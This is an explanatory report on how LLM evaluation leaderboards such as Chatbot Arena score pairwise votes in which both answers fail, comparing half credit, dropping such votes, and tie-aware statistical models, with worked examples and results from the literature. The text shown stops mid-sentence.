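# How to score a pairwise comparison when both answers fail

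## What a pairwise comparison records, and what it misses when both answers fail

Much of the evaluation of large language models relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a person or another language model (an LLM judge) reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. The evaluator turns thousands of these verdicts into win rates and a ranking. This works smoothly as long as at least one of the answers is usable. But sometimes neither answer does what the prompt asked, and the evaluator still needs a rule for scoring the comparison.

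Suppose a landlord asks two models for a notice about a water shut-off, in at most 50 words to fit on a door card. Model A returns 70 words, clear and courteous, with the date and hours at the start. Model B returns 110 words, repeats itself and leaves the date to the last line. Almost anyone would say A's notice is better, but neither is acceptable because neither fits on the card. The word limit is the criterion here, the stated requirement an answer must meet to be acceptable. A comparison in which neither answer meets the criterion is a joint failure.

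If both notices were trimmed to under 50 words but still differed in polish, the verdict on "which is better?" would stay the same. Somebody who sees only that verdict therefore cannot tell whether the landlord got a usable notice.

### The four-button ballot

The best-known collection of such verdicts comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that started in April 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes. The site then reveals the models' names. The ballot has four options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. A vote for A or B is a decisive vote.

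The site's founders chose comparisons because a large crowd of strangers will not share a grading rubric, so it is easier to ask them for a preference than for a score (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The "both are bad" button fits that reasoning a little awkwardly, because a voter who presses it is grading. The button was added slightly after the site launched, on 29 April 2023, five days after the public vote log begins, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). Its meaning was somewhat unclear at first. *Chatbot Arena* describes "tie" and "both are bad" together, as buttons for people who are unsure, whereas LMArena, as the company behind the site later called itself, tells voters that they may find both responses below their standards.

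The landlord thinks that both answers are bad and that A is better, but the site accepts only one vote. If the landlord votes "A is better", the log shows a normal win, with no sign that both answers failed. Voting "both are bad" records the failure but not the preference for A. So an unknown share of decisive votes come from voters who picked the less bad of two failed answers, and an unknown share of "both are bad" votes come from people who did prefer one.

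The tie button is also ambiguous. This report uses "acceptable tie" for a comparison in which both answers meet the criterion and the judge prefers neither. The data company Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ballot that closely fits this definition, with "both good" and "both bad" options alongside the two preferences. Arena's button is labeled only "tie". Most people who press it presumably think both answers are acceptable, since there is a separate button for bad answers, but they can also press it when both answers fail.

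### How common the two outcomes are

Arena logged 1,795,852 blind votes between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024. Chen and colleagues found that 17.0% of them were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties, so only 64.3% named a winner.

Figures for later votes are less complete. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied a release of about 140,000 votes from April to July 2025, whose vote field still has the same four values. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) pooled the English-language votes from that release with a release from the summer of 2024 and found 17% ties and 15% "both bad". The 15% covers both periods, so it isn't a figure for 2025 alone, but it suggests that joint failures persisted as models improved.

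Smaller samples vary more. *DIAL* (2026), a study of bias in LLM judges, used 7,738 Chatbot Arena records, in which "both bad" votes outnumbered ties by nearly two to one. *RSI Arena* (2026) ran the same kind of ballot for four days, online and at a language-modelling conference in San Francisco, and kept 1,291 votes after validity checks.

| Source | Votes | Decisive | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
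| Chen and colleagues, Arena, May 2023 to August 2024 | 1,795,852 | 64.3% | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Fradkin and colleagues, Arena in English, summer 2024 and April to July 2025 | 128,317 | 69% | 17% | 15% |
| *DIAL*, Chatbot Arena sample | 7,738 | 70.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% |
| *RSI Arena*, four days in 2026 | 1,291 | 77.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% |

These are shares of votes, so they don't exactly measure how often models fail people. Voting is voluntary, and a visitor who dislikes both answers can close the page. Arena also directs more of its traffic to pairs of models of similar strength, according to Chiang and colleagues, which probably increases the share of ties. A dataset can also contain only the outcomes its labels allow. The 1,199 human judgments that *DIAL* took from MT-Bench, an older set of comparisons, include 357 ties and no "both bad" votes, which probably reflects the labels on offer more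 than the quality of the answers.

### Four counts and a win rate

Every scoring rule for these votes starts from four counts. For a pair of models, let W_A be the number of comparisons that A wins, W_B the number that B wins, T the number of acceptable ties and F the number of joint failures. On Arena's ballot, "tie" votes approximate T and "both are bad" votes approximate F, with the mismatches described above.

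A win rate is the share of comparisons credited to a model. W_A and W_B enter it in the obvious way. For T and F the evaluator has to make two decisions each: whether to keep those comparisons at all, and how much credit A gets for them. In general form:

win rate of A = (W_A + k_T·t·T + k_F·f·F) / (W_A + W_B + k_T·T + k_F·F)

Here k_T is 1 if the evaluator keeps ties and 0 if not, and k_F is defined the same way for joint failures. A receives credit t for each tie and f for each joint failure, both between 0 and 1. Half credit means t = ½ or f = ½.

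Published win rates differ in these settings, even for ordinary ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) recomputes its results with ties dropped (k_T = 0), with ties as half a vote for each side (t = ½), and with every tie counted against one designated model (t = 0 for that model). A single formula can also score joint failures differently from ties. A survey of image generation, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), gives a common "win score" as wins plus half of the "both good" cases, divided by all cases, so t = ½ and f = 0. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* page codes Arena's 2025 votes in the same way: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 for a loss or a "both bad". Under that coding, the two models' win rates sum to less than one whenever F is above zero, so A's win rate no longer determines B's.

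### From votes to a ranking

A raw win rate depends on the opposition. A model that mostly meets weak rivals will look better than it is, and on a site with dozens of models no two face quite the same schedule. The usual correction is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength s and derives win probabilities from differences in strength:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

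Equal strengths give 50%. Under the same formula, the logarithm of the odds equals s_A − s_B, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at two to one and B beats C at three to one, A should beat C at six to one, or about 86% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. Fitting the formula means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Arena ranks models this way, according to its *FAQ*, and counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous. Giving each model a single strength is a simplification. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. However, correcting for such effects between related models barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

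Arena's scores look like chess ratings because they borrow the scale of the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. On that scale

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means a win probability of 64%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. What sets the original Elo system apart is the way it updates. After every game a player's rating moves by K × (S − E), where E is the score that the formula predicted, S is the actual score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss) and K is a constant that sets the step size. Chatbot Arena reported Elo scores in its early days and then switched to fitting all votes at once with Bradley–Terry, which Chiang and colleagues considered better for statistical estimation.

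Both formulas use only the difference between two models' scores. Adding 200 points to every score on the leaderboard changes no predicted probability, so the publisher has to fix one score by convention. LMArena fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 points, and Scale AI fixed Llama 4 Maverick at 1000. A score of 1114 therefore doesn't measure how often a model's answers are good enough for the people who asked. The formulas also allow only two outcomes, a win for A or a win for B. A tie customarily counts as half a win for each model, but there is no natural way to count a joint failure.

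### A model with a threshold

Chen and colleagues set out a simple account of how a voter arrives at "both are bad". The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities q_A and q_B and holds an acceptance threshold r, the quality that an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. Then:

- if the larger of q_A and q_B is below r, the vote is "both are bad";
- otherwise the voter prefers the answer with the higher quality.

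Only the better answer matters for the first step. If it clears the threshold and the other does not, the vote is an ordinary win. Quality here means quality as the voter perceives it, so it depends on the task and on how closely the voter reads, as well as on the answer. The threshold also depends on the voter and can change. In the same study, "both are bad" votes became more frequent over time even for pairs of models that had not changed.

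Some small numbers show how this differs from a comparison of strengths. Take a quality scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold of 5. Two weak models each produce answers of quality 2, 4 or 6, with equal probability and independently of each other. Two strong models do the same with qualities 4, 6 and 8. Within each pair the models are equally good, so the average difference in quality is zero and Bradley–Terry puts the chance of a win at 50% in both cases. Each pair has nine equally likely combinations of answers. If two acceptable answers of the same quality count as a tie, the nine divide as follows:

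| Pair | A wins | B wins | Acceptable ties | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Two strong models | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The weak models fail together in 44% of comparisons and the strong ones in 11%. This difference doesn't depend on the models being equal. With the same spread of answers, both models fail in six of the nine combinations when A averages 4 and B averages 2, but in none when A averages 8 and B averages 6, even though the gap is 2 points in both cases.

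Assuming independence in this example understates how often both models fail, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for both. Suppose the prompt alone determines quality, so that two weak models both score 2, both score 4 or both score 6. They then fail together two thirds of the time instead of 44%, although each model fails as often as before. F therefore can't be calculated from the two models' separate failure rates. Measuring it requires someone to judge the answers in pairs, or to grade both answers to the same prompt.

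A ranking model can include a fixed reference point. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), which fits separate scores for each prompt, adds an imaginary "bad" model with a score of zero. The predicted chance of a "both bad" vote then rises when both real models score low. Most evaluators handle F more simply, using one of four rules.

An evaluator can count a joint failure as a draw and give each model half credit. *CoArena* (2026), an arena for AI agents that operate computers, does this after storing "both unacceptable" votes under a separate label. The evaluator can also leave joint failures out of the count. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) excludes Arena's "both bad" votes but keeps ties as half-wins. A forced-choice ballot has no tie option, so the judge must name a winner when voting, however poor the two answers are. Finally, the evaluator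 can record joint failure as a separate outcome, as Fradkin and colleagues do when they model each vote as a choice between A, B and rejecting both.

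## Counting a joint failure as a draw

Chess gives each player half a point for a draw, and many evaluators score a joint failure the same way. They usually treat acceptable ties identically, so the two outcomes enter the win rate only as a sum. With N for the total number of comparisons, the general formula becomes

win rate of A = (W_A + ½(T + F)) / N

Counting a joint failure as a draw is defensible because a vote of "both are bad" names no winner. If one point has to be awarded, an equal split is the only division that doesn't imply a preference the rater didn't express.

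Half credit also keeps every prompt in the denominator. Suppose models A and B answer 100 prompts. A wins 40, B wins 20, they tie with acceptable answers on 15, and both fail on 25. Over all 100 prompts, A's win rate is 60% and B's is 40%. An evaluator who drops the joint failures gets a win rate for only the other 75 prompts, and the dropped prompts would be different for another pair of models.

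The two rates sum to one, so either rate determines the other. The Bradley–Terry model requires this, because in it the chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A sum to one. The Stanford AIMS Lab instead scores a joint failure as zero for both models. In this example, that gives 47.5% for A and 27.5% for B, which sum to 75%, so no pair of Bradley–Terry strengths can produce both figures.

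What half credit estimates is

P(A better) + ½ · P(tie)

where "tie" covers every comparison that ends without a winner. In practical terms, it is the chance of ending up with A's answer if you follow the judge's preference when there is one and toss a coin when there isn't. Statisticians use the same quantity to compare two groups of measurements, in the Mann–Whitney test, so it has a longer history than chatbot leaderboards do.

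There is also an argument against offering a separate "both bad" button. On Judge Arena, a site run by the company Atla, visitors compare language models that grade answers. In *Add "both bad" option*, a user called ChuckMcSneed asked for the button that Chatbot Arena has. Someone from Atla replied that "A", "B" and "tie" already cover every case without overlapping, and that "both bad" would invite further options such as "both good" and "both mediocre". The three options do cover every preference a voter could have, but they don't let the voter count a failure against both models. Another user in the thread had already raised this problem, describing cases where both models gave 4 or 5 out of 5 to something that deserved a 2.

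### A sequential test that tolerates half points

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, November 2026) adds a technical point in favour of half credit. It presents a test that checks after every vote whether the evidence is strong enough to stop. On three datasets, the test produced rankings nearly as good as those from the full data, using roughly 7% to 22% of the available judgments.

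The test works like a series of bets. Each model has a running total that starts at 1. After each vote, the evaluator multiplies A's total by 1 + λ(y − ½) and B's total by 1 − λ(y − ½), where y is 1 if A won and 0 if B won. The number λ, between 0 and 2, sets the size of the bet. When either total reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated chance of picking the worse model, the evaluator stops the test and declares that model better. With α at 5%, a total has to reach 20. If λ is 1, a win multiplies a model's total by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so a model that wins its first eight votes passes 20.

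The method protects against error because A's total cannot grow on average if A is the worse model. In that case, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however often the evaluator checks it.

The main analysis assumes that every vote has a winner. In an appendix, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues let y equal ½ for a tie and show that the guarantee still holds. The multiplier is linear in y, so its average depends only on A's average score. An average of 0.6 has the same effect whether it comes from wins and losses alone or includes some half points. Their upper bounds on the number of votes needed also still hold, and the small example shows why. A win and a loss together multiply A's total by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, whereas two draws leave it unchanged.

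The theorem shows that half credit is safe to use in this kind of test, but it gives no reason to prefer half credit to leaving joint failures out. The full procedure favours prompts on which a clear preference is likely, and weights each vote to correct for that selection. Without that selection, a draw uses up a vote but multiplies both totals by exactly 1, so an evaluator who made the same bets and threw the draws away would reach the same totals. The theorem also does not depend on whether either answer was any good.

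### Arena's scoring code, past and present

Chatbot Arena's early code counted joint failures as ties. The vote log labeled them "tie (bothbad)", and the Elo calculation scored both that label and plain "tie" as 0.5. The code appears in *Human level representation?*, a discussion thread started by ehalit. One participant first wrote that neither tie button affects the ranking, then noticed that both pull the two models' ratings together. Another wondered why the site had two buttons that did the same thing, but thought there was nothing else to do with ties unless the models also faced a hypothetical opponent.

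Arena kept the rule when it switched from Elo updates to a Bradley–Terry fit. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces the code from one of Arena's notebooks. The code pools the two labels, counts each win twice and counts each draw once for each side, which doubles the usual scores of 1 for a win and ½ for a draw. In the example with 100 prompts, A's total is 2 × 40 + 40 = 120 and B's is 2 × 20 + 40 = 80. If these are the only two models, the fitted chance that A beats B is 120/200, or 60%, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points.

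Other projects use the same default. *elo calculation*, a code file from another arena, gives both labels 0.5, as Arena does. The *Elo* function in Evalica, a general rating library, gives ties an adjustable weight, 0.5 by default. The same weight applies to every tie, so an evaluator who wants joint failures to count for less than acceptable ties has to separate them before calling the function.

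Arena's current rule is harder to determine. LMArena stopped maintaining the old code after it became a company and replaced it with an open-source package, Arena-Rank, which it describes as the code behind all its leaderboards. The label for a joint failure is now "both_bad". The example that accompanies *Arena-Rank* loads the votes and passes them to the package with their original labels, so the package itself must either convert "both_bad" into a number or drop it. Neither the package's announcement nor the example gives the conversion, and Arena's FAQ does not mention ties.

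Arena's published explanations do not establish how its leaderboard scores a joint failure today. Half credit is a reasonable guess, because it would continue the old practice and fits the method. The answer should be in the source code. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page updated in April 2026, Arena invites anyone to use that code to audit the leaderboard and says it has logged every change of method since July 2025.

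At least one part of LMArena's site still groups "tie" and "both_bad" votes together. In the newer interface, a visitor can ask a follow-up question after voting, and two newly drawn models answer it. If the visitor voted for one answer, both models receive that answer as context. LMArena applies a single, separate rule to "tie" and "both_bad" votes.

### What a joint failure does to two ratings

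The Elo update shows most directly what half credit does. Suppose model A has a rating of 1200, model B has 1000, and K, the step size, is 32. The expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((1000 − 1200)/400)) = 0.76

and B's is 0.24. Now both fail, and the voter presses "both are bad". Under half credit each has an actual score of 0.5, so the changes are

A: 32 × (0.5 − 0.76) = −8.3
B: 32 × (0.5 − 0.24) = +8.3

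The ratings move to 1191.7 and 1008.3, and the gap shrinks from 200 points to 183. A would have gained 7.7 points by winning and lost 24.3 by losing, so a joint failure lowers the stronger model's rating slightly more than a win would have raised it. With the step size of 4 used in *elo calculation*, the ratings would move in the same direction, but by only about one point per vote.

In chess, it makes sense for a draw to raise the lower-rated player's rating. A player who draws with a much weaker opponent has done worse than expected, which is some evidence that the two are closer than their ratings suggest. Applying this reasoning to chatbots assumes that draws indicate similar strength, and Arena's own votes give reason to doubt that. When both answers fail, the result can also look perverse, because the lower-rated chatbot's rating rises even though its answer was unusable.

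The effect of counting a joint failure as a draw depends on why both models failed. Some prompts are beyond both of them, such as a request for a document that neither can open. A scores only 0.5 on those prompts, even if it is the better model. Suppose A averages 0.76 against B on prompts that at least one of them can handle, and a fifth of all prompts are beyond both. A's average score over all prompts is then 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71, and the ratings settle about 154 points apart instead of 200.

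A defender of half credit can accept the smaller gap. If both models fail on a fifth of what people ask for, choosing A over B matters less to those people. This seems right for a score meant to describe the prompts that visitors actually bring. But if visitors start asking for harder things, the gap shrinks even though neither model has changed, and a reader of the leaderboard may conclude that B is catching up.

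### Models that give ties a probability of their own

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for ties, and half credit is something of a workaround. A more direct solution is to extend the model to three outcomes. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) developed the two standard versions, and Ameli and colleagues (2024) fitted both to Arena's votes in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*.

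In the Rao–Kupper model the judge sees the difference between two competitors with some random error, and names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold η (eta). Within that margin the judge declares a tie. This gives

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B − η)))
P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_B − s_A − η)))
P(tie) = (e^(2η) − 1) · P(A wins) · P(B wins)

Each competitor has to overcome a handicap of η to win. When η is zero, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With η = 0.5 and equal strengths, each side wins with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5) = 0.378. The probability of a tie is e^(2η) − 1 times the product of the two win probabilities, or 1.718 × 0.378 × 0.378 = 0.245.

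The Rao–Kupper threshold η applies to the difference between two answers, whereas the acceptance threshold r in the account of how voters reject answers applies to the quality of the better one.

Davidson's model starts from the idea that ties shouldn't disturb the odds between the two winners. It adds a third term, with a parameter ν (nu) that sets how common ties are:

P(A wins) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + ν·e^((s_A + s_B)/2))
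P(tie) = ν · √(P(A wins) · P(B wins))

P(B wins) has the same denominator as P(A wins), and its numerator is e^(s_B). Excluding ties, the odds of A against B are exactly those of Bradley–Terry, which isn't true in the Rao–Kupper model.

The two models behave differently as the gap between A and B grows. The table below uses η = 0.5 and ν = 0.65, so the models agree when A and B are equal.

| A's lead in Elo points | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
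|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% / 24.5% / 37.8% | 37.8% / 24.5% / 37.8% |
| 200 | 65.7% / 18.2% / 16.1% | 59.5% / 21.7% / 18.8% |
| 400 | 85.8% / 8.4% / 5.7% | 76.6% / 15.7% / 7.7% |

Davidson's model also gives half credit a justification beyond its use as a workaround. The formula for a tie contains e^((s_A + s_B)/2), which is the square root of e^(s_A) times the square root of e^(s_B). In the product of the probabilities of all the observed votes, each model's strength, e^s, therefore appears with an exponent equal to its wins plus half its ties. The fit uses no other information about a model's results. If every model meets every other equally often, ranking them by wins plus half of ties gives the same order as fitting Davidson's model. So if ties arise in the way Davidson supposed, half credit loses no information about the order.

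Both models use a single tie parameter for the entire leaderboard, but some pairs of chatbots tie much more often than others that are just as close in strength. Ameli and colleagues therefore let the tie threshold vary from pair to pair. Their data consisted of 1,374,996 Arena votes on 129 chatbots, which can form 8,256 pairs. Many of those pairs seldom met, so there were few votes from which to estimate a separate parameter for each. Their "factored" tie model instead gives each chatbot a short list of parameters and computes the threshold for a pair from the two lists.

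The error in predicted ties fell sharply on the votes used for fitting. On votes held back for testing, it halved with lists of ten parameters but not with lists of twenty, which looks like overfitting. The ranking of the chatbots hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, stayed between 0.96 and 1 across the versions, and 0.96 means that two rankings order only 2% of pairs differently.

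That stability is somewhat reassuring for anyone who uses plain half credit for a ranking. But the factored model still has only three outcomes, a win for either side or a tie, so "both are bad" votes can only count as ties or be left out. Its results show that better modelling of ties barely affects the order, but they don't test whether joint failures should count as ties.

### One parameter for two different outcomes

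The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both make a tie most likely when the two systems being compared are equally strong, and less likely as the gap in strength widens. That is plausible for ties in which both answers are acceptable. But if voters reject any answer below a certain quality, the chance of a joint failure depends on how weak both systems are.

The small example with qualities from 0 to 10 and a threshold of 5 shows the conflict. If joint failures and acceptable ties both count as draws, 56% of comparisons between the two equally weak models, which average 4, are draws, compared with 33% for the two equally strong models, which average 6. Both pairs are evenly matched, so a statistical model with one tie parameter has to predict the same draw rate for both. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the fitted rate would be 44% (an η of about 0.96 in the Rao–Kupper model), which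 is 11 points too low for the weak pair and 11 too high for the strong pair.

The problem gets worse when one of the weak models is compared with an even weaker one that averages 2. The gap between their average scores is then 2 points instead of 0, yet the share of comparisons without a winner rises from 56% to 67%. Neither the Rao–Kupper nor the Davidson model can produce more draws as the gap widens, whatever the value of its parameter.

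With thresholds that vary by pair, the factored model could match all three rates by giving the weak pairs a high η and the strong pair a low one. But a high η would fit two excellent models just as well if their answers almost always satisfied the voter equally. The fitted parameters would show that a pair often ends without a winner, but not whether the answers were good.

Plain half credit loses the same information. Suppose updates to A and B turn all 25 joint failures in the 100-prompt example into acceptable ties. People now get a usable answer every time, where before a quarter of their prompts failed. But the win rates are still 60% for A and 40% for B, and A's lead is still 70 points.

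The best reply is that a ranking is meant just to put models in order, and only the relative part of a vote matters for that. Bradley–Terry scores couldn't express absolute quality anyway. On this view, a joint failure should be neutral in the ranking, and a publisher who cares about failures can report their frequency in a separate column.

This reply holds up well for the order of two models judged head to head, because A's half-credit win rate is above 50% exactly when A has more wins than B, however many times both fail. It holds up less well for the size of the gap between them. In the same small example, a model averaging 4 against one averaging 2 wins three combinations, loses none and shares six failures, for a half-credit win rate of 67%. A model averaging 8 against one averaging 6 wins six, loses one and ties two, for 78%. The difference in average quality is 2 points in both cases,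 but joint failures reduce the weaker pair's Elo gap to about 120 points, compared with about 218 for the stronger pair.

Distances between scores matter because leaderboards publish them and readers convert them into probabilities. In the Elo formula, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%. If the fit counts a comparison with no winner as half a win for each model, and the pair has the same share of decisive votes as Arena's log for 2023 and 2024, the leading model wins about 46% of comparisons, loses 18% and gets no winner in 36%. Nearly half of the comparisons with no winner would be joint failures.

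## Leaving joint failures out of the count

A vote of "both are bad" doesn't point to either model, so it can't help to show which one is better. An evaluator who takes this view drops joint failures and compares the models on the votes that remain. Most evaluators who do this drop ordinary ties for the same reason, and the win rate becomes

win rate of A = W_A / (W_A + W_B)

In the example with 100 prompts, where A wins 40 and B wins 20, A's win rate is 60% if each tie counts as half a win. Leaving out all the ties raises the win rate to 40/60, or 67%, and A's lead from 70 Elo points to 120. Moondra and colleagues' version leaves out only the joint failures and keeps the 15 acceptable ties as half-wins, which gives a win rate of 47.5/75, or 63%.

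The drop rule is common in tables of head-to-head results. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, charts win fractions for "non-tied" battles only, although the site's early Elo code gave half credit for ties. Since the vote log labeled joint failures as a kind of tie, the chart probably leaves them out too. *Model Rankings*, from a comparison site at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), also excludes ties from its win rates and shows how many decisive votes each pair received.

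Dropping joint failures leaves only wins and losses, the two outcomes the Bradley–Terry model allows. It also restores the 200-point lead, which fell to about 154 points when both models failed a fifth of all prompts and each received half credit for those failures.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in real votes on pairs of models that had not changed. On those pairs, a growing number of "both are bad" votes took the place of decisive votes. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 percentage points a month, standard error 0.13). A half-credit win rate for the same pairs would have drifted towards 50%.

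### The sign test and its ties

Statisticians argued about the same choice long before chatbots existed. The sign test compares two treatments using only the direction of the difference in each pair of observations. If the treatments are equally good, a plus and a minus are equally likely, so the number of pluses should follow the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the treatments are equally good. John Arbuthnot applied the idea to births of boys and girls in 1710, and *The Statistical Sign Test* (Dixon and Mood, 1946) provided tables for up to 100 pairs.

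A difference of zero has no sign. Dixon and Mood proposed counting half of the zeros as pluses and half as minuses, but in a 1951 textbook, Dixon and Massey advised omitting them. Hemelrijk (1952), in *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present*, proved that the test is more powerful, meaning more likely to detect a real difference, when zeros are omitted. The advantage grows with the share of ties.

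In the example with 100 prompts, A wins 40 of the 60 comparisons that have a winner. If the evaluator drops the other 40, the two-sided p-value is 0.013. If the evaluator splits them evenly, A has 60 out of 100 and the p-value is 0.057. At the usual 5% level, only the first result would count as evidence that A is better.

The split test loses power because it treats all 100 comparisons as coin tosses. The 40 comparisons without a winner each gave A exactly half a point and added no random variation, so the test overestimates how much the total varies by chance. An evaluator can easily correct this by testing the difference in wins. A has 20 more wins than B, and if the models were equal, that difference would have a standard deviation of about √60, or 7.7. The lead is therefore 2.6 standard deviations whether the evaluator drops the draws or counts each as half a point. Hemelrijk's theorem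 is more an argument against testing half points carelessly than against giving half credit.

Krauth later took the zeros into account in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties* (1973) and claimed that the resulting test was the most powerful possible in large samples. Irle and Klosener corrected Krauth in *Note on the Sign Test in the Presence of Ties* (1980) and showed that for certain hypotheses no single test is best against every alternative.

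*A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties* (Bian, McAleer and Wong, 2010) proposes using the observed share of ties to estimate how much the difference between pluses and minuses would vary by chance. In simulations with ten pairs each, where a plus had a 40% chance, a minus 10% and a tie 50%, the trinomial test detected the difference 31% of the time and the sign test 19%. For large samples, the paper's proof of an advantage covers only cases where the sign test would detect the difference less than half the time. Ties can help to calibrate a small test this way, but they still don't count in favour of either side.

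### What decisive votes estimate

In the notation of the sign test, where p₊ is the probability of a plus and p₀ that of a tie, the share of decisive votes that go to A estimates

P(A better | there is a winner) = p₊ / (1 − p₀)

This is a conditional probability. In the example it is 67%, but A gives the better answer on only 40% of all prompts.

Dey, Manjourides and Randles (2019), in *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests*, explain when leaving out ties matters, using a study of 20 patients whose heart rates were measured before and after a drug. The rate rose in 15 patients, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 2. The usual sign test leaves out the unchanged patients, so its p-value is 0.0075 whether there are 2 of them or 22. Dey and colleagues suggest testing the median change instead, so that every unchanged patient counts as evidence of no effect. With the same 15 rises and 3 falls,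 the p-value is then 0.022 with 2 unchanged patients, 0.57 with 12 and 0.96 with 22.

They advise dropping the zeros if the question is which direction of change is more common, and keeping them if the question is what typically happens. On the first question, model A is clearly ahead, with twice as many wins as model B. But the median outcome across the 100 prompts is a comparison that neither model wins.

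A statistics course page at the University of Minnesota is harsher and calls dropping zero differences "honest cheating". Its example starts with a test in which 21 of 25 differences are positive (p = 0.00046), then adds a million zeros. The p-value doesn't change, although the two treatments now give identical results in almost every case. If the million zeros were prompts on which both models failed, A's win rate under the drop rule would still be 84%. That figure would be correct, but it would be a poor reason to pay more for A, since both models would fail on almost every prompt.

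### Whether draws help to predict the next vote

If a draw is evidence that two models are close in strength, ratings updated after draws should predict future votes better than ratings that ignore them. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that read images. In each set, 30% to 40% of the votes were draws.

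Tang and colleagues used four rating systems: Elo; Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, which also track how uncertain each rating is; and a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after every vote. Each system processed the votes in chronological order, using its current ratings to predict each result before updating them. It predicted a draw if the two models' expected scores were close enough. (TrueSkill has its own draw margin.) They tuned the margin for a draw on the first 5% of votes and measured accuracy on the rest.

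They then repeated the run but left the ratings unchanged after every draw. The system still had to predict the draws. As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random, in case making fewer updates helped by itself.

| Rating system | Relative change in accuracy, draws ignored | Relative change, random updates ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated vote by vote | +1.1% | −0.1% |
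| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

These are averages over the three datasets, and the absolute gains are small. On the search votes, for example, the share of results that Bradley–Terry predicted correctly rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. But the gains were consistent in direction, and the design if anything favoured the runs that used draws, because Tang and colleagues had tuned the margin on those runs. Ignoring draws also improved the predictions of draws themselves at every margin they tried.

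The likely reason is that when a draw comes from the prompt rather than the models, half credit adds noise to both ratings. Elo may gain most because its step size stays fixed however much data it already has on a model. The experiment covers only ratings that are updated after each vote, so a leaderboard that fits all votes at once, as Arena's does, could gain less.

To find out where draws come from, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. They report that votes on the easiest prompts were 1.37 times as likely as other votes to be draws (the risk ratio), and votes on the most objective prompts were 1.35 times as likely. If 33% of other votes were draws, for example, about 45% of votes on the easiest prompts would be. This makes sense, since almost any model can name the capital of France, and when a question has one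 right answer, voters have little reason to prefer one correct response over another.

The gap between the two models' ratings hardly affected whether a vote was a draw. Across all 106,000 text votes, the risk ratio stayed close to 1 except in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps, where it fell to between 0.89 and 0.96. Tang and colleagues conclude that draws mostly reflect the prompt and are a poor sign that two models are equally strong.

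### Ties between evenly matched models

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* provides evidence for the opposite view. It compares pairs of models from Arena that have at least 200 decisive votes, and measures how close each pair is by its preference margin, the distance between a model's share of decisive votes and 50%. Pairs with smaller margins tended to have higher tie rates (correlation −0.575). The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs and 21.1% among pairs with a margin of at most 0.1. The second figure probably rests on very few pairs, because only 6 of the 34 in the main analysis had margins that small.

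An appendix to the paper recalculates the margins under three treatments of ties. The table shows the 10th-percentile margin, which nine in ten pairs exceed, and how many votes an evaluator would need for a 90% chance of detecting a margin of that size.

| Treatment of ties | 10th-percentile margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.133 | 186 |
| Half a vote to each model | 0.105 | 300 |
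| Count all of them against one designated model | 0.093 | 385 |

The exact figures need some caution. The main text gives 0.082 for the 10th-percentile margin with ties dropped, and the paper's own formula, 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, would give about 149, 239 and 304 votes for the margins in the table. The pattern is more dependable, because for half votes it follows from arithmetic:

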